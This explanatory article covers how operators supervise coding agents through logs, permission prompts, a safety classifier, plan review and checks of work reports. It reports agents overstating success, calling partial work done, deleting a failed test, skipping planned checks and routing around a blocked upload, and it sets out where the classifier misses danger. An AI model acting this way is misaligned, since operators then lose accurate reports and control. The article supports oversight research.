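# Supervising a long-running coding agent by reviewing its work and its memory

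## What a coding agent leaves behind to check

A coding agent is an AI system that plans software work, edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. Its operator is the person who gives it the work and answers for the result. An agent that works on one project for weeks produces more code, reports and notes than one person can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) relays one developer's account that a week's output grew from a few hundred lines of code before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after. The operator therefore has to choose what to look at, how closely to look, and how much to conclude when nothing looks wrong.

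### How the loop runs

An agent consists of a large language model, which only produces text, and a harness, the ordinary program around it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. The smallest of the eleven harnesses it compares has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, a command line.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the operator's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, or a closing message to the operator. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text it sent before, and sends the longer text back. This can repeat hundreds of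 times before the model sends a closing message. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, share this core design. The whole loop is 18 lines long in Ark, a small teaching agent that Valente (2026) built and documented in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an operator who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so an operator who was not watching can learn which steps the agent took only from what it left behind.

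### Why the agent keeps notes

The model retains nothing between requests. As Valente explains, the harness has to rebuild and resend whatever the model needs every time, and the context window limits how much text one request can hold. Ark sends the four most recent rounds plus a short summary of which files the agent has read and what it has searched for. Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter version. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A new session starts with none of the old conversation.

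Memory between sessions hardly matters for a ten-minute job, and Ark starts every run with an empty memory. But weeks of work take many sessions, and without notes the agent would know no more about the project at the start of the fortieth session than at the start of the first. So the harness lets the model write to files that outlast the session. A memory record is a note of this kind, which the harness keeps outside the model and loads into later sessions. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, the agent rereads a rulebook and its task lists at the start of each session, so that lessons, in the operator's words, "stick even though each session starts fresh".

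Memory records are either facts or rules, and one sentence in Anthropic's manual for Claude Code gives an example of each. "The API tests require a local Redis instance" is a stored fact, which anyone can check by switching off Redis, a database program, and running the tests. "Always use pnpm, not npm" is a stored rule about which of two rival tools to use for installing software packages. Nothing on the machine makes it true or false, so the test is whether the work goes better when the agent follows it. In the manual's example, the operator dictates both notes. Rules that the agent has inferred from its own earlier work are harder to judge, since the operator may never have had an opinion on the matter.

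### Six kinds of evidence

By the time the agent stops, the operator has six kinds of thing to look at.

| Item | Who or what produces it | What it establishes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, before or during the work | What the agent proposed to do |
| Log | The harness, as each command runs | Which commands ran and what came back |
| Changed code | The model composes it; version control software works out which lines differ | Exactly what differs from before |
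| Test results | The test program, on tests that may come from the operator or from the agent | That this code passed or failed these tests |
| Work report | The model, in its closing message | What the agent told the operator |
| Memory records | Mostly the model; the harness stores them | What later sessions will have to go on |

The middle column matters because how far a record can be trusted depends on what produced it. The harness creates a log entry of two test failures by running the tests and copying the output, while the model itself writes the work report's claim that all tests pass. Usually the two agree, but when they don't, the log is the better guide to what happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a record "instrumented" if the running software emitted it and "declared" if the agent reported it about itself. It ranks instrumented records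 as the strongest and declared records as the weakest. Between them it puts "inferred" records, which are links that a person or another model worked out afterwards, such as a judgement that one step caused a later failure.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For a coding agent, the equivalent of the database is the changed code. Bolin notes that the code is often the main output, but that every turn still ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The operator sees this message first, and it is short, in plain English, and the easiest item to believe.

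Logs also need care because they usually contain the model's own words alongside the commands. The session logs described in GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, for example, show both the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. Software records the tool use, but the reasoning is the model's own account, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can mislead. A model may cite a passage that played no part in its answer, or fail to mention a memory record that did influence it. The same researchers also found that the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed report no protection against someone altering a log later, so it matters where the log is stored. Claude Code keeps its session log as a plain text file on the operator's own machine. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps the log apart from the environment where the agent's code runs,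 which should make it harder for a stray command to damage the log.

According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code deletes old session logs after a set period but keeps memory files until the operator or the agent edits or deletes them. A fact can easily remain in memory after the only log entry that would have confirmed it has been deleted.

A machine produces test results, but a pass is only as informative as the tests behind it, and someone has to choose what to test and which tests to run. An agent that can run any command can run three tests out of three hundred and truthfully report that they passed. Ark always runs the same fixed command, so the model can't choose which tests to run.

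### Does the check scale, and does it depend on trust?

Operators check at every stage of the work. The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

A check scales if the human time it takes per change falls as the agent delivers more changes. A change is one unit of work handed over, with the lines of code it added, altered or removed. If H(n) is the hours an operator spends on the check when the agent delivers n changes, the check scales if H(n)/n falls as n rises. Computer time doesn't count towards H(n), because a test run that lasts all night costs money but doesn't take up anyone's attention.

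It also matters whether the verdict would have been different had the agent been wrong. If it would have been the same, the check depends on trust, because the operator is relying on the agent's judgement. Suppose 10 changes in every 100 contain a fault. A reviewer who recognises half of the faulty changes and approves all the sound ones approves 95 changes, of which 5 are faulty. This reduces the share of faulty changes from 10% to a little over 5% of those approved. A reviewer whose check depends on trust approves all 100, so the share stays at 10%. The operator has spent time on the check and learned nothing about the code, but probably feels more confident anyway.

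The reviewer in that example has a detection rate of only 50%, meaning that they recognise half of the faulty items they look at. They can catch more by slowing down or asking a colleague to look as well. But more effort does not help a check that depends on trust, because its result is the same whether or not the fault is present.

How much a reviewer has to trust the agent depends on what they are checking. A reviewer can use a log to confirm whether the agent ran the tests without taking the agent's word for it, but the log may not help them judge whether those were the right tests.

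All four combinations of the two properties occur, and one small fault can illustrate them. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of €100 or more, but the agent writes code that gives it only on orders above €100. A customer who spends exactly €100 then pays full price.

Tests written by the operator scale well and don't depend on trusting the agent. Before the work began, the operator wrote a test with an order of exactly €100. That test now fails, revealing the fault. It will also run on every later change without anyone's attention. New features need new tests, but the work of writing them grows far more slowly than the code does.

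Tests written by the agent scale just as well, but relying on them here requires trusting the agent. The agent may test only orders of €50 and €150, which both pass even though the code is wrong. Or it may include an order of €100 but take the expected price from its own code's output. Such tests can still catch a crash. Valente recorded a similar failure when Ark was asked to rename a function. Ark changed the function and the test it could see, but left another part of the program using the old name. The visible tests passed, but the tests Valente had hidden from Ark failed.

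Reading every line of code does not depend on trust. When the operator reaches the comparison with 100, they can see "greater than" where the shop's rule calls for "greater than or equal to". A tired reader might well miss the fault, but it is visible in the code. This method does not scale, because twice as much code takes twice as long to read.

Approving a long explanation after reading it fails on both counts. Suppose the agent writes three clear, well-organised pages about the discount, including a statement that orders of €100 or more now qualify. The operator spends ten minutes reading them and approves. The agent would have written that statement whichever comparison the code contained, and the next change will come with another three pages to read. This may feel like the most diligent of the four checks, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

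### One month of work, in invented numbers

All the checks that follow use one example with invented figures. In one month, an agent delivers 200 changes to its operator. At the end of the month, it holds 150 memory records, of which 110 are facts and 40 are rules.

If a proper review takes ten minutes for a change and five for a memory record, the operator needs about 46 hours a month to review everything, with a little over 33 hours for the changes and 12 and a half for the memory records. That is more than a full working week, which is unpleasant but possible, though ten minutes is not long for a change of several hundred lines. Reviewing four such agents this way would take more than 180 hours, which is more than a full-time month of work.

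The 150 records need the smaller share of those hours, but they are no less risky than the code changes. A faulty change does damage wherever that code runs, while a faulty memory record goes back to the model in later sessions and can cause the same mistake in any number of next month's changes. The operator can check the 110 stored facts against the evidence, if it still exists. The 40 stored rules are harder to check because the operator has to find out whether the work is better with each rule than without it, and no single log entry can show that.

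## Approving plans and actions before they happen

Requiring approval lets the operator stop a mistake before the agent makes it. A harness can hold a single command until the operator approves it, or block all edits until the operator accepts a plan. Approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer database, and less for edits to source files, which version control can restore in seconds.

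### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is a request that the operator approve one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, shows the action, and waits for an answer. Because the prompt shows the command itself, an operator who understands it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it.

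The hard part of approving an action is understanding what it will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in that script, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (a few reports involve both). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts in existing products and finds that the most common kind, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information. Even a fuller prompt may not be enough, because the operator may need information from outside the action itself, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden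 Workflow* (2026). For example, a prompt to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the folder has been backed up, though the deletion is ruinous only if it hasn't.

The number of prompts also grows with the amount of work. If each of the 200 changes in the example month triggers 15 prompts, there are 3,000 prompts to review, which take more than eight hours at ten seconds each and 25 hours at thirty seconds each. People cope by paying less attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when a deadline was close, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical reviewers of the same agent, one who gets five requests and one who gets hundreds. The first reads every request, while the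 second has stopped reading by the three-hundredth routine approval and lets the one bad action through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve without reading, since most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt might also approve 97%. Settings files provide stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing approval for shell commands, and nearly all of those approvals were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Experienced users approve automatically more often than beginners, according to Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus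 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Without an automated check, many operators would therefore realistically let commands run unchecked.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions also make it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In this mode, the harness sends actions to a classifier instead of prompting the operator to approve them. The classifier is a second model that only allows or blocks each action.

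Most actions never reach the classifier. The harness first applies any operator rules for allowing, refusing or asking about particular commands. It then lets through nearly all reading and nearly all edits inside the project folder, because version control can reverse those edits. Shell commands, network requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier, which receives the operator's messages and the agent's commands. The harness strips out the agent's explanations and the output of earlier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that removing the explanations is meant to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own account, and the check takes none of the operator's time. But the classifier is by default another Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's misjudgements.

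When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. In an unattended run, nobody can give approval, so the action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

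The classifier works in two passes, and Anthropic measured both before the August launch. The fast first pass leans towards blocking, and it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees. A slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first pass flagged. This cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both passes could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

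In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated such a phrase as consent. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 development and operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and found that they work better when the scope of permission is explicit. Operators can make the scope explicit by naming the exact branch or job. They can also state limits such as "don't push", which the classifier enforces as long as the message is not lost when the conversation is shortened. For limits that must always hold, Anthropic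 recommends a deny rule.

Auto mode checks only for dangerous actions. The edit that wrongly excludes orders of exactly €100 from the shop discount is an ordinary change inside the project folder, so auto mode would allow it without sending it to the classifier.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the switch is an experiment that a research vendor ran for the company. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

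The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole picture:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Adding a typical human approver after the classifier would therefore have helped very little in this experiment.

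Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

These results may not fully carry over to real work. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be with their own files. A developer also knows which folders and databases matter, and might spot a dangerous command that a visitor would miss. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones would presumably get past people more often. The objections can't easily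 account for a gap of 75 percentage points. But 13.6% is the detection rate of an average person clicking through prompts, and the experiment did not measure the rate for a developer who reads every one.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people did much better in a different setting. In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The published counts imply that the group with standing rules stopped about 40% of the seven. Approving each action stopped 20 percentage points more than standing rules did, and the automated reviewer stopped 14.5 points more, so people did about as well as the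 model or slightly better. The people approving each action had only 18 prompts to answer and no coding to do in between. The two results are consistent if people can judge actions reasonably well when there are few requests but become unreliable when there are hundreds.

The standing rules did badly because most of them put the decision off until a prompt appeared, and participants then approved actions they hadn't requested. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133.

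Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

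This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database has good reason to choose manual approval, and mistakes there do more damage in either mode. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. The comparison makes it hard to argue that auto mode has been a disaster in practice, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

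If the measured rates carried over to the example month, and six of the 3,000 actions were dangerous, an operator answering prompts like an average tester would stop fewer than one of the six. The classifier would stop about five, but it would also block around a dozen harmless actions. After most of those blocks, the agent would retry without needing the operator. It is a lot to expect an operator with other work to do to catch five dangerous commands among 3,000 prompts.

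Reviewing every action is much less work when the agent needs only a dozen commands to change a live system, and Anthropic advises operators to review the actions themselves in that case. In March the company had already conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. An operator can combine manual approval and auto mode in the same project, since a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands still works in auto mode. Someone who reserves prompts for deployments and database changes might see five in a week, and has a fair chance of reading them all.

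### Approving the plan instead

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because the button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning", so many refusals are probably requests for improvement. People who ask for a plan have also usually already decided to read it. Still, a rate this high suggests that users consider plans before responding.

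In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then writes a plan. It normally can't make edits until the operator approves the plan. The operator can rewrite the plan directly, send it back with comments, or accept it and choose whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode.

A plan is easier to judge than its steps, partly because one decision covers many actions. To judge "keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days, then remove them for good", the operator only has to know what the product should do, which they usually know better than the agent does. They would have to know the tool and the state of the machine to judge a deletion command. A plan also puts the steps in order, so the operator can see when a backup is missing before a deletion. They can correct a plan with a sentence, while correcting finished code may mean throwing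 it away.

How well plan review works depends on what the plan includes. An operator can spot a mistake in "apply the discount to orders above €100" before any code exists, but not if the plan only includes "add the volume discount". It is harder to notice that the agent failed to look at something, because a polished plan gives no hint of it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners. One had received a plan that relied on a connection made impossible by the company's network rules, which were in another team's wiki. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later.

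### Whether agents carry out the plan

Approving a plan settles what the agent should do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will do it. In most harnesses, the plan is only more text in the model's context.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix real bugs, most of them with some version of a standard plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and confirm the fix. They scored each run with

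PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where PPC is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, POC the share it carried out in the right order, and PPF a measure that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that reads the code, edits it and stops has done two phases of four in the right order, with nothing extra. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of about 0.63.

Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and raised the number of bugs fixed, which suggests that the plan loses influence as the conversation grows. Departing from the plan wasn't always a mistake. Some agents fixed bugs without a plan that they had failed to fix with one,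 because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and then try to make it pass. But agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with none, so approving a plan carelessly can leave the operator worse off than not asking for one.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a run as faithful only if every scorable step appeared in the declared order. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports, between 12% and 25% of runs passed, depending on the model. Agents followed longer plans less often, with one model keeping to 22% of its plans of four or five steps and fewer than 4% of those with more than ten. When the harness enforced the plan's structure, the share of bugs fixed rose from 36% to 44%. Both studies used small or older models, and stronger ones may well keep to their plans better.

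Felder and colleagues tested whether newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out what human reviewers had added to a plan. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in WAYPOINT, a tool that lists the agent's assumptions and attaches a checkable criterion to each phase. The agents then implemented all 32 plans without supervision. They carried out 42 of the 51 traceable commitments that developers had put into the accepted plans. The rate was 11 of 18 under the ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 under WAYPOINT. The commitments differed between the two groups, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

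Under the ordinary plan mode, agents dropped seven commitments, six of which concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small increments. Agents tended to skip the parts that developers had added to check the work. All 32 results passed all the researchers' tests of required behaviour, even though one agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. An operator who looked only at the test results would have thought that feature was finished.

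Agents adhered better to plans with WAYPOINT, but developers took 18 minutes to review and revise each plan, compared with about 8 in the ordinary mode, including time spent waiting for revisions. If each plan in the example month covers ten changes, the operator reviews 20 plans, which takes about six hours with WAYPOINT and under three in the ordinary mode. As output grows, so does review time, unless each plan covers more changes. Those plans would be longer, and agents in Oota and colleagues' study followed long plans least.

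### Check-ins at milestones

A check-in partway through the work is one way to avoid that problem. The operator approves a long plan once, and the agent stops at agreed points so that the operator can compare progress with the plan. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at a random point in a ten-change plan. If the operator reviews the work only at the end, about five later changes will build on the mistake on average. A stop after the fifth change reduces that to two or three, provided the operator recognises the mistake. Over the month this means 40 stops, far fewer than 3,000 prompts.

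Developers seem to like reviewing an agent's work at checkpoints. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up. The same paper cites a 48-person experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. But people can prefer checks that catch few problems. The better argument for checkpoints is indirect. Testers in Anthropic's experiment were at their best early on, agents drift from long plans, and reminders bring them back.

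An agent may not stop for approval even when asked to. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without pausing for clarifying questions, and in Felder and colleagues' study, the commitments that agents dropped included delivering work in small increments. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code written instructions to ask before making certain kinds of change. A second model judged that four of the eleven edits called for a check-in, and Claude Code asked before two. This was a single run on a small demonstration project, but the result is consistent with the studies of plans.

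A stop that the harness enforces is more dependable than one the agent has to remember. In Claude Code, the operator can set a rule that forces a prompt whenever the agent tries to push its work to the shared repository, so the operator can review the work at each push even if the agent has forgotten the plan. When the prompt appears, the operator still has to look at something other than the agent's progress summary, because an agent that has silently dropped the planned tests can still write "phase two complete".

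## Comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions

The work report is the quickest thing for an operator to read. At a minute each, the 200 reports from the example month take a little over three hours. But reading them is also the check that relies most on trusting the agent, so to find out whether a report is true, the operator has to compare it with the log.

### How reports go wrong

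Agents sometimes report actions they never took. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places. For one of them, a button on a chart, the agent had loaded the tooltip code but never attached it.

Some agents report test results that turn out to be wrong. In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (2026), the developer Holloran describes two agents that each reorganised the automated checks that run when someone submits code. Both reported that the tests passed and the work was ready for review, but their changes failed within minutes because renaming a job had broken tests that look for jobs by name.

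Agents also call partial work complete. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that announced "Integration Tests Converted" after deleting a test it had failed to convert.

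An agent may also pass on false claims from a subagent, a second agent that it launches to do part of the work. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

Even accurate reports leave out most of the work. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 sessions. Agents mentioned about one action in eleven, though some omission is expected in a summary. More worryingly, the reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in the sessions where the agent had abandoned it. The study's validation check failed, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the reports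 thin but do not call them false.

### Where the 22.58% comes from

Smyth and colleagues cite a finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. The percentage is a share of episodes, so it does not mean that more than a fifth of sessions contained a false report.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search coding-agent sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting was one of seven main labels, and an episode could have several. It applied to 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Even if each of those had occurred in a different session, they would have affected less than 18% of sessions.

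That ceiling applies only to false reports that somebody complained about in the conversation. If the developer believed the report, or fixed the problem without mentioning it, there was no episode to count. The study therefore doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

Tang and colleagues also found that the share grew between February 2025 and April 2026. Misalignment episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message over the same period, so the larger share doesn't show that false reports became more common. When the researchers analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either. Command-line sessions had a higher share than code editor sessions (26.7% against 20.4%) and made up more of the later data, which may explain part of the increase.

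### Claims that agents took back

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these self-reporting episodes from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was false or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, from 258 cases, by comparing the agent's reports with its records.

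| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised fuller results, but the search page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent blamed silent audio on one component without having isolated it |
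| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent reported that a fix was on a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Some claims belong to two categories. The percentages cover only errors that a user caught and an agent conceded, and subtler errors may be split among the categories quite differently.

Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. In the slowest tenth of cases, it took at least nine messages. The agent that had pushed to the wrong repository tried another push, which left the pull request unchanged, before it found where its work had gone.

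To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers drew a separate sample of 435 work reports, at most one per session, and checked their claims against the records. They found at least one unfaithful (false or unsupported) claim in 162 reports, or 37%, and three or more in 57. This sample doesn't depend on user complaints, so it better indicates how often an operator will encounter the problem than the 22.58% figure does. But it comes from public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, and companies' private work may differ.

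The 37% includes small errors as well as serious ones. Zhang looked for severe cases in 8,600 real sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found that agents misrepresented their success in around 2%. The methods differ, but the two results are consistent if most unfaithful claims involve small errors, such as a miscounted to-do list, rather than serious ones, such as a deleted test. An operator can expect to find errors in many reports, but only a few will be serious.

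### Reviews that agents didn't finish

Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming directly with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files. The tasks include checking a payments service before release, looking for security holes in a billing system, and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fits within the models' context windows, nothing is broken, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. An agent could therefore do the whole job, or do part of it and say so.

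The researchers tested 12 models, most of them 20 times on each task, for a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if the agent or any of its subagents had seen even one line that appears in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. The table gives the percentage of each model's runs with each outcome.

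| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
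| Four open-weight models | 39 | 15 | 8 | 38 |
| All runs | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often failed to mention what it had skipped, so it would have looked like the most honest of the twelve models if only false statements had been counted.

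The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that left gaps in their review missed more of them. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%. But when an agent admitted a gap, its users at least knew that the review was unfinished.

Using subagents improved the agents' work more than their reporting. In another 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file. But when their reviews were incomplete, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model.

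The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 80% figure therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and an agent asked to fix one function may do far better. Newer models have also come out since. Still, people like to use agents for long, tedious reviews.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is partly to blame. If a grader sees only a convincing final message, claiming to have finished gets the same reward as finishing and takes less work. They haven't tested this explanation. OpenAI, however, attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

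### What developers measure themselves

Developers now test whether a model's report matches its actions, and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported how models summarised a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

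This seems to conflict with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 misled the user in 75% of its incomplete reviews. The most likely reason is that the two evaluations cover different kinds of reporting. A failed test leaves an error message in the text the model is summarising, but no such message appears when the agent never opens a file. If that is right, operators can trust a recent agent's reports of failures it ran into more than its claims to have covered everything.

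Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes an automated audit in which the new model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. It was also less likely to ignore explicit constraints, but the card describes it as less honest under pressure when a system prompt asks for a false statement. For the next release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports broader testing that includes longer tasks and impossible ones, where the only honest report is an admission of failure. According to Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card for Mythos 5.2 also covers impossible tasks and honesty. Such tests help an operator choose a model, but they don't show whether a particular report is true.

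### Matching claims to log entries

To check a report, the operator first splits it into statements that could each be true or false on their own. For each statement, they decide which log entry would have to exist if it were true. Ideally, they do this before opening the log, because almost any successful command looks reassuring to someone who hasn't decided what to look for. They then mark each statement as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

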